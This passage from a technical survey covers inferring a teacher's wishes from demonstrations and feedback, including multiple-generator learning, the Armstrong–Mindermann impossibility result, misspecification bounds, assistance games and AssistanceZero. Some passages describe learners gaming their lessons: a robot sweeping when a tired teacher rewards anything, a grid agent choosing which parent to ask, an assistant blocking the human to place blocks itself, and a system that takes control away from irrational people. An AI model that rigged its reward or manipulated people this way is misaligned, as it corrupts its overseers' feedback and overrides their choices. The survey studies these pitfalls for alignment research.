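The number of pairs grows quickly once teacher models have adjustable parameters, and the exact sums soon become impossible to compute. Cederborg and Oudeyer start with two deliberately crude substitutes. In the first, programmers supply typical interaction histories for each kind of teacher. After a set number of interactions, the learner picks the kind whose histories look most like its own and never changes it. In the second, each new signal adds a point to the teacher model that came closest to predicting it, and the learner uses whichever model has the most points. Both improve on a single fixed interpretation. A less crude version tracks a limited set of candidate teacher models, as the learner in step one did with utility functions, and uses each set to revise the other.

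These methods still look for one teacher model that covers everything. The people in the experiments praised, guided and encouraged with the same control, sometimes within the same lesson. Cederborg and Oudeyer's multiple-generator algorithm therefore builds the teacher model out of several habits, which they call generators. The habits are not rivals, since one person can have all of them. Each habit has a rule for producing signals and a tendency to come into play in certain situations. These are the examples they give, in a slightly shortened form:

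| Habit | When it tends to occur | How the learner can use the signal |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrating again | After a failed attempt, perhaps with an irritated look | As a demonstration, possibly a more careful one than usual |
| Commenting on progress | During eye contact, or after many similar attempts | As a comparison with the learner's recent performance |
| Scoring with the buttons | Depends on the teacher's mood and on how much they have demonstrated | As a mixture of absolute and relative performance |
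| Punishing a breakage | With a surprised and angry face | As a reaction to the breakage, not to the rest of the attempt |
| Encouraging | After many failures, when the robot looks sad | It can ignore the signal |
| Looking at an object | After the learner handled that object badly | As a clue to what went wrong |

The algorithm starts with rough guesses about everything and then repeats four steps.

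1. *Work out which habit produced each signal.* For every signal in the record, the learner estimates the probability that each habit was responsible. This depends on how readily the habit comes into play in that situation, and on how likely it is to produce that signal if the current estimate of the utility function is right.
2. *Update the utility function.* The learner goes through the record again with these probabilities. A press that was almost certainly encouragement now has little influence, and one that was almost certainly a judgement has a great deal.
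3. *Update the habits.* With the new utility function, the learner re-estimates how each habit works. Suppose that a teacher said "good robot" when a basketball narrowly missed the hoop. If the learner has since found out that the teacher only cares whether the ball goes in, the comment cannot have meant that the shot was a success. The teacher must praise attempts that come closer than earlier ones.
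4. *Update when each habit occurs.* The learner looks at the situations in which each habit seems to have been at work, such as encouragement after a run of failures, and adjusts its tendencies to match.

In the flat, suppose that the teacher sometimes judges and sometimes encourages, and that the robot initially guesses that 30 per cent of signals come from the encouraging habit. C and L start out equally likely. After a plus for sweeping, step one gives a probability of 0.41 that the teacher was encouraging. Step two lowers the probability of C from 0.5 to 0.31. On the next pass, the probability that the plus was encouragement falls to 0.36, because a teacher who approves of sweeping has become more likely.

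The robot has to start each pass over the record from the original prior. If it instead updated its latest probabilities on the same evidence a second time, the probability of C would fall from 0.31 to 0.17 even though the teacher had done nothing new.

The method closely follows *expectation-maximisation*, a standard statistical technique for problems with two unknowns, each of which would be easy to estimate if the other were known. In the textbook case, points come from several overlapping bell-shaped clusters, and the unknowns are the clusters themselves and which cluster each point came from. The technique starts with a guess at one unknown, uses it to estimate the other, and alternates between them until the estimates settle. Here the signals correspond to the points and the habits to the clusters. The utility function is an extra unknown that affects several habits, so a mistake about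 it can distort many of the assignments at once.

Cederborg and Oudeyer say that the algorithm's chances of finding a solution depend on the same things as for classical expectation-maximisation, including the number of dimensions and the size and quality of the data. Such methods improve on a starting guess step by step, so they can settle on an explanation that is better than similar ones but not the best available. In the flat, a robot that starts with 0.9 for C attributes the plus for sweeping to encouragement with probability 0.59, compared with 0.32 for a robot that starts with 0.1. The first robot therefore discounts much of the evidence that could have lowered its probability for C.

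More data will not always help. Suppose one teacher only wants the flat to look clean and always judges what the robot does. Another wants the dust gone, judges the robot when it vacuums or leaves the dust, and encourages it whenever it sweeps. Both press plus with probability 0.9 after vacuuming, 0.9 after sweeping and 0.2 after leaving the dust. If the robot may assign habits to situations this freely, no record of button presses in full view distinguishes the two teachers, and the robot's conclusion depends entirely on its prior (its starting guess). Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems establish a far more general form of this problem.

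### Using one kind of signal to decode another

The two teachers in that example press the same buttons, but their tone of voice may differ. Suppose the robot has found that presses meant to encourage come with a soothing tone 80 per cent of the time, and presses meant to judge only 10 per cent of the time. If both habits are equally likely beforehand, a plus for sweeping leaves C at 0.48, almost where it started, when the tone is soothing, and lowers it to 0.27 when the tone is ordinary. The tone is an imperfect indicator, but it helps the robot decide how much weight to give each plus.

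To learn what the tone means, the robot needs cases in which it already knows what the teacher wanted. Cederborg and Oudeyer suggest finding them in tasks it has already learned from another kind of signal. If the robot has learned a task from demonstrations, and its record of that period includes button presses, then it knows the right action, the action it took and the teacher's response. Working out how the teacher uses the buttons is then an ordinary problem of learning from labelled examples. The robot can identify any presses that rewarded obvious failures and look for a tone of voice or facial expression that accompanied them. It can also create such cases, for instance by failing at a familiar task on purpose.

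A learner can decode demonstrations in the same way. A teacher throwing a ball at a target may miss often, and the learner cannot at first tell the failures from the successes. If the task is simple, it may still work out the goal from many attempts. It then knows which attempts failed and can check how the teacher looked after each one. If a particular grimace tends to follow a miss, the learner can use it to filter the demonstrations of a harder task, where it has seen too few throws to work out the goal from them alone. Cederborg and Oudeyer stress that the filter does not have to be very good, because removing only some of the failures is still better than imitating them all.

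Cederborg and Oudeyer describe an extension of inverse reinforcement learning in which the teacher says things like "go left" and "bad robot". The learner starts out knowing what some of the phrases mean and works out the rest while it learns the task. Later versions relaxed the requirement that the learner know some phrases in advance, and added recordings of the teacher's brain activity, a signal with no obvious meaning. *A Formal Approach to Social Learning* also includes an experiment in which a learner estimates the task and the meaning of the teacher's evaluative comments at the same time.

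The approach requires the learner to already understand at least one kind of signal reasonably well in some situations. A mistake in that initial understanding leads to others. If the robot has wrongly concluded from a few demonstrations that its teacher wants the dust gone, it will mistake the teacher's sincere approval of sweeping for mere encouragement. It will then take the teacher's ordinary voice for a soothing one, and discount sincere praise for the next task as well.

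## Can behaviour separate what a teacher wants from how the teacher errs?

In step two, the learner had to work out the teacher model, but it knew how common each kind of teacher was. Step six removes that knowledge. The report covers step six before steps three to five because it continues the same problem.

According to Cederborg and Oudeyer, nothing changes from the learner's point of view. Its starting hypotheses still amount to a prior, which it can improve by estimating from many teachers' records how common each kind of teacher is.

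The calculation in step six is the same as in step two, but its result is less informative. In step two, a learner that gave a hypothesis a probability of 0.8 was right about 80 per cent of the time. In step six, the 0.8 depends partly on a designer's guess, and records from more teachers can correct that guess only if the records differ between kinds of teacher. The last section described two teachers whose button presses are identical, although one wants the flat to look clean and the other wants the dust gone. Suppose a learner has records from 1,000 households, and 700 show this pattern of presses. The learner now knows how common the pattern is, but the 700 teachers could be all of one kind, all of the other, or any mixture.

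### One behaviour, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how general this problem is. They assume that the learner already knows exactly how the environment works and what the person would do in every situation, including those that never come up, so watching the person would teach it nothing more.

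Armstrong and Mindermann call whatever turns a reward function into a policy a *planner*, p. The planner contains all of the person's rationality, biases and lapses, so it is a teacher model for demonstrations. A planner and a reward function R fit a policy π if p(R) = π. They prove that any reward function can fit any policy, given the right planner. Their one-line proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces π.

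A case with two actions shows what this does to the learner. Suppose a teacher can either vacuum the dust up or sweep it under the rug, and always vacuums. Only four planners are possible if the teacher never acts at random:

| Planner | If the teacher prefers vacuuming | If the teacher prefers sweeping |
|---|---|---|
| Does what the teacher prefers | Vacuums | Sweeps |
| Does the opposite | Sweeps | Vacuums |
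| Always vacuums | Vacuums | Vacuums |
| Always sweeps | Sweeps | Sweeps |

Four of the eight combinations fit the behaviour, two in each column. If the learner gives all eight the same prior probability, its probability that the teacher prefers vacuuming starts at 0.5 and is still 0.5 after a thousand demonstrations.

Now suppose the designer gives "does what the teacher prefers" a prior of 0.7 and each of the other planners 0.1. The probability that the teacher prefers vacuuming rises to 0.8 after one demonstration and stays there. If the designer instead gives the 0.7 to "does the opposite", the same demonstration lowers the probability to 0.2, so the direction of the update depends entirely on the designer's assumption about people.

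The same reversal works in any environment. For every planner p there is a planner −p that treats each reward function as p would treat its negative. A perfect optimiser of R therefore behaves exactly like a perfect anti-optimiser of −R. Watching the teacher in more environments can resolve some of the ambiguity about rewards if the learner already has a correct model of the teacher, but it cannot show whether the teacher is optimising R or anti-optimising −R.

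Knowing that all teachers err in the same way would not solve the problem either. If one planner explains a thousand teachers with different wishes, its negative explains them equally well with every wish reversed. Assuming a shared planner does rule out a planner that ignores rewards, because all the teachers would then behave alike.

*Regret* measures how much value the learner can lose through this ignorance. It is the value of the best available policy minus the value of the policy the learner follows. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the learner does, its regret is at least half the largest possible under some reward function. Suppose the preferred action in the flat is worth 1 and the other −1. A robot that always vacuums risks a regret of 2. Choosing at random lowers the worst case to 1, and no policy does better.

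The researcher Paul Christiano has used the term *easy goal inference problem* for inferring someone's goals from unlimited data on their behaviour. The problem is easy only in that the learner never runs short of data. The learner still has to decide which parts of the behaviour were mistakes.

That decision also affects what the learner may do to people. Suppose a shopper buys a product after seeing a manipulative advertisement. One planner-reward pair describes a rational shopper who wants the product, and another describes a shopper who doesn't want it but whose judgement the advertisement has overridden. Both predict the same purchases, but a system that adopts the first has a reason to show more advertisements. Armstrong and Mindermann say that a system overrides someone's preferences when it puts them in a situation where their own behaviour leads to high regret. They add that a system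 with the right reward function for an irrational person could often achieve more of that reward by taking control away from them, because this framework doesn't represent the value of deciding for oneself.

### Why a preference for simple explanations does not help

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann asked whether a learner could choose among planner-reward pairs in the same way. They measured a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it.

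Every pair that fits the behaviour already contains the policy, because running the planner on the reward function produces it. The program for a pair therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. Several absurd pairs come within a few instructions of this minimum:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces the policy regardless. The reward is zero everywhere.
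- The person wants exactly what they do, slips included. Each action they take has a reward of 1, every other action has 0, and the planner picks the highest immediate reward.
- The person always does what they least want. Each action they take has a reward of −1, every other action has 0, and the planner picks the lowest.

A sensible pair and its reversal are also about equally complex, since two minus signs turn one into the other. A small difference in length could still matter, because under the usual simplicity prior each extra bit of program halves the probability. A pair three bits shorter than its reversal would be eight times as likely. But the shorter pair need not be the right one, since an instruction to take the maximum is no shorter than an instruction to take the minimum.

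These results assume a "reasonable" programming language, meaning one in which such small changes take little code. Someone could design a language in which the single character 0 stands for the right planner and reward function, but only if they already knew the right pair. Armstrong and Mindermann also found that counting a program's running time as well as its length does not rule out the absurd pairs. Limiting only the planner's complexity or only the reward's fails too, because some absurd pairs have a trivial planner and others have a trivial reward.

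They could not prove that a sensible pair is more complex than the absurd ones, and offer this as a conjecture. One argument for it is that human error is so detailed. In experiments on *anchoring*, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A full account of a person would need to give the size of this effect and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what is rational also differ between American and Indian participants, and some people change their minds about their own choices after hearing an argument. A sensible pair would have to include answers to many such questions that the policy does not determine.

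The conjecture is plausible, but much of the problem does not depend on it. Without it, a simplicity prior might not favour the absurd pairs, but it would still give the learner no good reason to prefer a person's wishes to their exact opposites.

This argument depends mainly on two premises, that the learner will consider any planner and that it has only behaviour as evidence. A designer can reject either premise.

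### How wrong can the teacher model be?

Most methods of inverse reinforcement learning reject the first premise by assuming a single planner, usually a perfect or a Boltzmann-rational one. This avoids the impossibility result, but real people do not behave quite as either model predicts. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works out which mismatches are harmless. The learner in the paper has unlimited data and finds a reward function that explains the data under the model it assumes. It passes one test if the learned reward has the same optimal policies as the true one, and a stricter test if the two rank all policies in the same order.

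A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality passes the easier test as long as the teacher takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. Suppose a teacher vacuums half the time, sweeps 30 per cent of the time and leaves the dust 20 per cent of the time, for reasons unrelated to the Boltzmann formula. If vacuuming is best, the learner will still conclude that it is. To be sure of passing the stricter test, the learner can be wrong only about the value of β, the teacher's reliability. A learner that assumes a perfect teacher has no guarantee of passing either test if the teacher departs from that model, because it interprets the teacher's mistakes as preferences.

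The eater of sweets from the first section fails even the easier condition. If they would rather protect their teeth but give in on nine evenings out of ten, a learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality will conclude that they prefer the sweets, and more evenings of data will make it more confident in that conclusion.

The learner also has to know the discount factor γ, which sets how much less the teacher values later rewards. Skalse and Abate showed in 2022 that a wrong γ removes the guarantee on both tests, but presumed that a nearly correct γ would give nearly correct results. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they examined this presumption using a distance between reward functions. The distance isn't affected by differences that leave the ranking of policies unchanged, such as potential shaping and scale. It is 0 if two reward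 functions rank all policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders.

Their theorem on discounting has these conditions:

- The world has finitely many states and actions, the teacher can reach every state, and in at least one state the choice of action affects what happens next.
- The teacher model predicts the same behaviour for any two reward functions that differ only by potential shaping with the model's own γ. This holds for both perfect and Boltzmann-rational teachers.
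- The learner assumes one discount factor and the teacher uses another.
- The true reward and the learned reward can be any reward function.

Under these conditions, the learner is not guaranteed to find a reward function within any distance below 0.5 of the true one, however close the two discount factors are. An error of 0.5 is large, though Skalse and Abate slightly exaggerate it when they describe rewards at that distance as nearly orthogonal, or almost unrelated. The distance corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, whereas orthogonal rewards are 90 degrees apart.

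The kitchen example from the discussion of shaping shows how a tiny difference in γ can matter so much. Suppose the kitchen has a potential of 10,000 and the learner assumes γ = 0.9. As before, the gain on entering (now 9,000) and the discounted loss on leaving cancel out, so the learner has no evidence against these extra terms. If the teacher's γ is 0.91, the discounted loss is 9,100, and a one-step visit brings a net loss of 100. The learner may end up with a reward function that makes the kitchen a place to avoid almost whatever the alternative, when the teacher has no such wish.

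The theorem concerns the worst case, and a learner that prefers small rewards would have no reason to add 10,000 for the kitchen. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible reward functions might restore the guarantee, but the restricted set must still include the true one. Their earlier paper gives an example in which only one kind of step earns any reward. A wrong discount factor is harmless there, but only because discounting does not affect which policy is best.

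Skalse and Abate prove a similar theorem for a learner that is slightly wrong about how the teacher expects actions to change the world. Mistakes about which options the teacher had can also be serious. If the vacuum cleaner was away for repair and the learner doesn't know it, a teacher who sweeps dust under the rug appears to prefer that to vacuuming. Skalse and Abate report that Freedman, Shah and Dragan found some mistakes of this kind to be catastrophic.

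Another theorem covers small errors in the behaviour the learner observes. Suppose vacuuming is worth 0.01 more than sweeping to a Boltzmann-rational teacher with β = 1. The teacher vacuums 50.25 per cent of the time, and a teacher with the opposite preference would do so 49.75 per cent of the time. An error of half a percentage point is therefore enough to reverse the learned preference, which puts it at the largest possible distance from the true one. This case is less worrying than it sounds, because the distance ignores how much the teacher cares, and this teacher hardly cares which task is done.

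In an experimental study cited in Skalse and Abate's longer article on ambiguity and misspecification, Chan and colleagues (2021) used many models of human error from behavioural psychology. They found that a wrong model of the teacher could lead to large errors in the inferred reward, but that making the model more accurate reduced them. Better teacher models are therefore useful, even though the theorems rule out a general guarantee for a model that is only nearly right.

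### Assumptions that separate wishes from errors

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the learner needs *normative assumptions*, beliefs it cannot derive from observation alone about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational. They point out that people constantly judge what others want and when they err, and that these judgments often agree. The impossibility result applies to people too, so people must share some such assumptions.

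Most inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people discount the future by the same factor at every step. Psychologists have found that people are better described by *hyperbolic discounting*, in which value falls quickly over short delays and more slowly over long ones. Evans and colleagues have studied how to infer rewards from people with approximately this bias.

Suppose a reward t days away feels worth its full value divided by 1 + t. Eating sweets is worth 6 immediately, and healthier teeth are worth 10 a day later. When the sweets are on the table, the teacher compares 6 with 5 and eats them. In the shop a day earlier, the teacher compares 3 with 3.3 and doesn't buy any. Someone who refuses to buy sweets but eats them when a guest brings some therefore gives the learner evidence of a conflict, which the hyperbolic model explains as a temptation that overrides a larger value.

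But their behaviour doesn't establish that eating the sweets was the mistake. Someone could argue that the person at the table knows what they enjoy and the person in the shop worries too much. The learner classes eating the sweets as the mistake because its model treats the undiscounted values as what the teacher wants, which is a normative assumption.

**Several kinds of signal.** Cederborg and Oudeyer accept that a learner must assume something about the teacher's signals, for example that demonstrated actions are more likely to be good than random ones, or that good actions tend to receive higher scores. But they argue that one such assumption can be enough, because the learner can use the signal it understands to interpret the others.

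This works, but the learner needs that one assumption. Suppose the teacher demonstrates vacuuming and also presses plus when the robot vacuums. The teacher may want vacuuming, demonstrate it sincerely and use plus for approval. Or the teacher may want sweeping, demonstrate the opposite of what they want and use plus for disapproval. Because the signals agree, the learner can tell that both are straightforward or both are reversed, but not which. Speech and facial expressions are also behaviour, so adding them leaves the same two possibilities.

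**Tasks with a known goal.** If the learner knows that the teacher wants vacuuming, and the teacher then demonstrates vacuuming, it can reject the planner that does the opposite of what the teacher wants. This resolves the reversal for tasks whose goals are known. To apply what it has learned to other tasks, the learner must assume that the teacher errs in similar ways on them, which may not be true. Cederborg and Oudeyer mention a teacher who is clumsy with heavy objects. Demonstrations with light objects would make this teacher look more reliable than they are. The learner must also learn the goal from a person who states it or from another signal that it already knows how to interpret.

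**Learned models of bias.** Instead of writing down each bias, a designer can let the learner estimate the planner from data. Shah and colleagues (2019) tested methods that learn the teacher model and the reward function in separate steps and, according to Skalse and Abate, concluded that the approach faces significant practical difficulties. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a promising method of this kind that starts from a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit someone who errs systematically. It assumes that the true planner is close to noisy rationality and that the learner can train on examples for which it knows the reward. Learning the biases reduces how much the designer has to specify in advance, but the learner still needs the starting point and the known rewards to distinguish a planner from its reversal.

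**Evidence from inside the teacher.** The impossibility result describes a person only by their actions and leaves out the thinking that produced them. Armstrong and Mindermann give a poker example in which the thinking matters. Alice has a full house, which Bob can beat only if he holds one unlikely pair of cards, but he is playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and believe, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and believe, based on his confidence, that he will. These goals are opposites, but calling is sensible in both cases given what she believes.

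If Alice were a computer program, her code could separate what she wants from how she errs. One version of the program would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above one half. The other would estimate the chance from Bob's manner and call if it was below one half. But the code helps only if a variable labelled "chance of winning" really represents that chance. With a human Alice, the learner would have to work out what her brain activity represents, which is another problem of interpretation. The learner could also watch her play when she knows Bob's cards, but it would then be assuming that she acts on her wishes when well informed.

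**Judgements in human writing.** People often write about what others wanted and where they went wrong. A language model trained on this writing could give the learner a prior over motives and mistakes that no designer would have to write by hand. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the prior comes from other people's judgements and not from the teacher's actions alone. The learner would still have to assume that those judgements are mostly sincere and right. It would also have to decide whose judgements to follow, because people disagree about what is rational. A teacher whose habits look foolish to most writers may want something unusual.

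## What changes when the learner chooses what to try and ask?

In steps one and two, the learner has only a fixed record of past interactions. In step three, it can act while the teacher watches, so it can look for the evidence it lacks. As in step two, it knows how common each kind of teacher is, and the teacher sees everything that happens.

### Choosing an informative action

A learner may be unable to tell whether its teacher rates the quality of each action or only rewards improvement. Cederborg and Oudeyer suggest repeating an action to find out. If the action went well the first time, a teacher who rates quality should approve again, while a teacher who rewards improvement has seen no improvement to reward. For example, the teacher might press plus after the repeat with probability 0.9 if they rate quality and 0.2 if they reward improvement.

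*Entropy* measures uncertainty in bits. For hypotheses with probabilities p, it is

H = −Σ p · log₂ p

Two equally likely hypotheses have an entropy of one bit, and a certainty has an entropy of zero. The *expected information gain* of an action a is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the teacher's response:

G(a) = H(now) − Σ P(f | a) · H(after f)

where the sum runs over the possible signals f.

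If the two hypotheses start out equally likely, the teacher presses plus after the repeated action with probability 0.55. A plus raises the probability that the teacher rates quality to 0.82, which leaves an entropy of 0.68 bits. Without a plus, that probability falls to 0.11, which leaves 0.50 bits. The expected entropy is therefore 0.60 bits, down from 1 bit, so the learner gains 0.40 bits on average by repeating the action. If the learner instead does something clearly better than anything it has done before, both kinds of teacher press plus with probability 0.9. Either response then leaves the hypotheses equally likely, so the learner gains no information.

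In step three, the teacher may also lose interest or stop responding because the learner seems not to be learning, has finished learning or keeps doing the same thing. Cederborg and Oudeyer treat this as part of the teacher model, so it needs no new notation. But the learner now has to weigh what it can learn from an action against the signals it may lose later.

### Information that changes nothing

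Gaining information does not always improve what the learner does. In the flat, one sweep in full view also gains 0.40 bits, this time about whether the teacher wants the flat to look clean (L) or the dust gone (C), because the chances of a plus are again 0.9 and 0.2. As in step one, sweeping becomes the better policy only after a second plus, so the robot will go on vacuuming however the teacher responds to a single sweep.

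A second sweep can make the first one useful. But a robot that judged each experiment only by its immediate effect on the policy would never make the first sweep, so it would never get to the second.

Cederborg and Oudeyer define an action's usefulness as how much it is expected to improve the final policy. Calculating this means averaging over every utility function, every teacher model and every possible signal, which takes too much computation even for one action. One substitute is to maximise the information gained about u*, although some of that information may be useless, as with the first sweep. Another is to maximise the information gained about the teacher model, on the reasonable assumption that a learner who understands the signals will find u* more easily.

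A more radical substitute is to maximise surprise, but Cederborg and Oudeyer warn that a television showing static would then hold the learner's attention indefinitely. If each speck is black or white with equal probability, it carries one bit of surprise, slightly more than the 0.99 bits in the teacher's response to the repeated action. The surprise in the static is all noise, whereas 0.40 bits of the surprise in the teacher's response are information about what kind of teacher the learner has. The other 0.60 bits are noise that would remain even if the learner already knew this.

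### Learning while working

Cederborg and Oudeyer judge the learner only by its final policy. This keeps step three simple, but it means the robot could drop a vase to see how the teacher reacts without penalty. They explicitly leave aside the trade-off between learning a task and performing it.

In a real flat, the robot loses value by experimenting. While C and L are equally likely, sweeping is worth 0.5 on average and vacuuming 0.9, so the first sweep loses 0.4. If the teacher presses plus, a second sweep loses another 0.08. The whole experiment loses 0.445 on average and adds 0.0225 to the value of each later cleaning, so it is worthwhile only if the robot will clean the flat at least about twenty more times.

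An *assistance game* includes both the drawbacks and the benefits in a single total. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines it as a game for two players, a human and a robot, who share one reward function. Before play begins, a starting state and a set of reward parameters θ, which describe what the human wants, are drawn at random. Only the human sees θ, but both players know how likely each value was. At every step, both see the state of the world, choose an action and see what the other did. Both try to maximise the same discounted sum of rewards.

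The game has no separate reward for teaching or learning. A question is worth asking if the answer is likely to increase later rewards by more than the reward lost to the delay, and the same condition applies to giving a demonstration. Dropping a vase therefore lowers the robot's reward even if the human's reaction is informative.

Because θ is the only thing hidden from the robot, finding the best pair of strategies amounts to solving a POMDP, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed. In this POMDP, an imaginary coordinator sees everything that both players see and gives the human a rule for what to do under each value of θ. The robot only has to remember its current probabilities for θ. But the number of rules grows exponentially with the number of values θ can take. With three actions and ten values of θ, the coordinator has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, rules to choose from at each step.

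*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removed this exponential factor by using the fact that the human has full information. The method also works for humans who are not perfectly rational. In the larger games it made solvable, the human taught, the robot interpreted the human's actions as teaching, and the pair earned more reward as a result.

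A solution of this kind describes how well the human and robot could do if they had agreed on their strategies beforehand. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program the human, so a real robot also has to work out which strategy its human is using.

### Why a good teacher does more than perform the task well

Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that the teacher performs a task as if nobody were watching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a small game about office supplies to show why a teacher who wants the robot to learn should sometimes act differently.

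The human values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, where θ is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. The human first makes two items, in any combination. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. If the human ignores the robot, they make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot infers only that θ is below 0.5. Its best guess is 0.25, so it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, those two items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot infers that the human cares about both and makes 50 of each, worth 50.

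The best strategy is to make one of each when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. At the lower limit, two staples followed by 90 more are worth 92 · (1 − θ) = 51, the same as the mixed items. An expert who ignored the robot would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5. Averaged over all values of θ, teaching raises the total only from 69 to about 69.3 in this game, because most humans have a preference strong enough for an ordinary demonstration to reveal what the robot needs to know.

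Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching in a simulated navigation task. An expert demonstrator went straight to the most rewarding place and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. A teaching demonstrator visited other rewarding places too. Across 500 random reward functions, teaching led to better results on all three measures, including how much reward the robot later lost through its mistakes. The robot learned best when it expected the human to be good but imperfect. If it expected perfect behaviour, too many reward functions predicted the same path.

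In *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022) trained both the teacher and the learner. Two simulated robot arms worked with three coloured blocks and 35 possible goals. Suppose the red and green blocks are together, the blue one is further away, and the goal is to have blue next to green. If the teacher moves the blue block to the others, it is unclear whether the teacher wanted it near green or near red, but moving the green block to the blue one makes the goal clear.

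A *pedagogical* teacher earned an extra reward in training whenever it could infer its goal from its own movements. A *pragmatic* learner received the same extra training. In 500 situations chosen because one demonstration could serve two goals, 64 per cent of the ordinary teacher's demonstrations were ambiguous, compared with 9 per cent of the pedagogical teacher's. The table shows how often the learner identified the demonstrated goal, multiplied by how often it could reach the goals it was set.

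| Teacher | Learner | Score with 100 demonstrations per goal | Score with 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Ordinary | Pragmatic | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| Pedagogical | Ordinary | 0.31 | 0.76 |
| Pedagogical | Pragmatic | 0.62 | 0.82 |

Teaching helped most when demonstrations were scarce. With 100 demonstrations per goal, the learner's extra training made more difference than the teacher's, which is encouraging for robots whose human teachers have had no training. But the learner inferred the goal by working out what it would have been trying to do if it had made the same movements. That works well for two identical robot arms but may work less well with a human teacher, whose body and habits are different. The teacher also told the learner after each demonstration whether it had guessed the goal correctly.

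Teaching can go wrong if the teacher and learner don't share conventions. In his 2021 thesis, Hadfield-Menell considers a human who tells a robot which of several slot machines to play but doesn't know at first which machine pays best. The human can encode what they have learned so far in these instructions. If the robot knows the code, the pair can learn as fast as possible. If it decodes the instructions wrongly, their results can be arbitrarily bad.

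### An assistant for a game with 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals

Earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduced one in Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A human and an assistant build a house from blocks, but only the human can see the blueprint. Both players gain one point for each correct change to a block and lose one for each incorrect change.

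Laidlaw and colleagues needed a simulated human before they could train an assistant. Two simulated humans trained to maximise reward, one of them approximately Boltzmann-rational, predicted people's actions poorly and built houses far too fast, finishing at least 96 per cent of a house in five minutes, compared with 42 per cent for real people. Models that imitated recordings of five people predicted individual actions well but built too slowly because their small errors accumulated. The best compromise combined imitation with planning and finished 44 per cent.

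Once the simulated human is fixed, the assistant faces an ordinary POMDP. The best version of a standard reinforcement learning algorithm built only about 7 per cent of the house. An assistant that doesn't yet know the goal usually places blocks wrongly, so the algorithm soon learned to do almost nothing. AssistanceZero learns to predict the blueprint and the human's next action, then uses these predictions to search through possible plans. It built 27 per cent of the house and reduced the simulated human's work from 200 block changes to 158.

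Laidlaw and colleagues then had real people work with an assistant trained with the better human model. Participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. The assistant also learned from corrections. When it built the walls too high and the participant removed one block, it removed the others.

These results show that an assistant can act usefully while still very unsure of the goal. They cover only half of the assistance game, because the simulated human followed a fixed strategy and did not learn to teach. The training also depended on a collection of houses with known blueprints, and nobody has comparable data on what households want.

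Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding the standard algorithm only for the assistant's own correct blocks. They warn that this could be dangerous because the assistant might stop the human from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

### Steering the lesson

A learner that chooses its own actions can influence the evidence it learns from. This does not matter if it treats the teacher's wishes as a fixed fact and interprets the signals correctly. When the robot sweeps in full view, the probability of L rises to 0.82 with a plus and falls to 0.11 without one. Weighted by how likely each response is, these average 0.5, the robot's starting probability, so it can expect to learn something from sweeping but cannot expect sweeping to raise the probability of L on average.

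Now suppose the robot still uses this updating rule but has learned that the teacher comes home tired and presses plus in the evening with probability 0.9, whatever the robot does. If it sweeps in the evening, the expected probability of L is 0.9 · 0.82 + 0.1 · 0.11, or about 0.75. A teacher with wish L is easier to satisfy, because sweeping is worth 1 to them and vacuuming only 0.9. A robot built to score well by whatever utility function it ends up with therefore has an incentive to sweep in the evening. A rule that allowed for tiredness would remove this incentive, because the probability of L would stay at 0.5 after an evening plus.

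Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, give general definitions. They describe a learning process as a rule that gives a probability to each reward function R after each complete history h of actions and observations. The process is *riggable* if the agent's choice of policy can change the average reward function that it expects to end up with. It is *uninfluenceable* if the environment alone determines how likely each reward function is, so that the history serves only as evidence about the environment:

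P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

where the sum runs over the possible environments μ. In an assistance game, θ is fixed before play begins, so learning about it is uninfluenceable as long as the robot's model of the human is correct. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that assistance games remove the incentive to deceive, because the assistant's reward depends on the true goal and not on human feedback. Their argument relies on the same condition once the assistant leaves the simulator, where it has only its model of the human to connect what people do with what they want.

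Armstrong and colleagues illustrate rigging with a child who asks a parent which career to pursue and will adopt whichever answer they get. A banker collects rewards more easily than a doctor. If the child already knows that their mother will say "banker" and their father "doctor", they can determine the career by choosing which parent to ask.

In a simulated version on a small grid, an agent can collect money, worth 10 if the correct career is banker, or a stethoscope, worth 1 if it is doctor. Each step subtracts 0.1 from the score, and the mother's answer counts as correct. When the agent knew that she would say "banker", it still walked over to ask her before taking the money, which reduced its score from 9.9 to 9.5. When it knew that both parents would say "doctor", it avoided asking. Without an answer, its learning process treated the two careers as equally likely, so it took the money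 and expected a score of 4.9. Under the correct reward function it scored −0.1, whereas going straight to the stethoscope would have scored 0.9.

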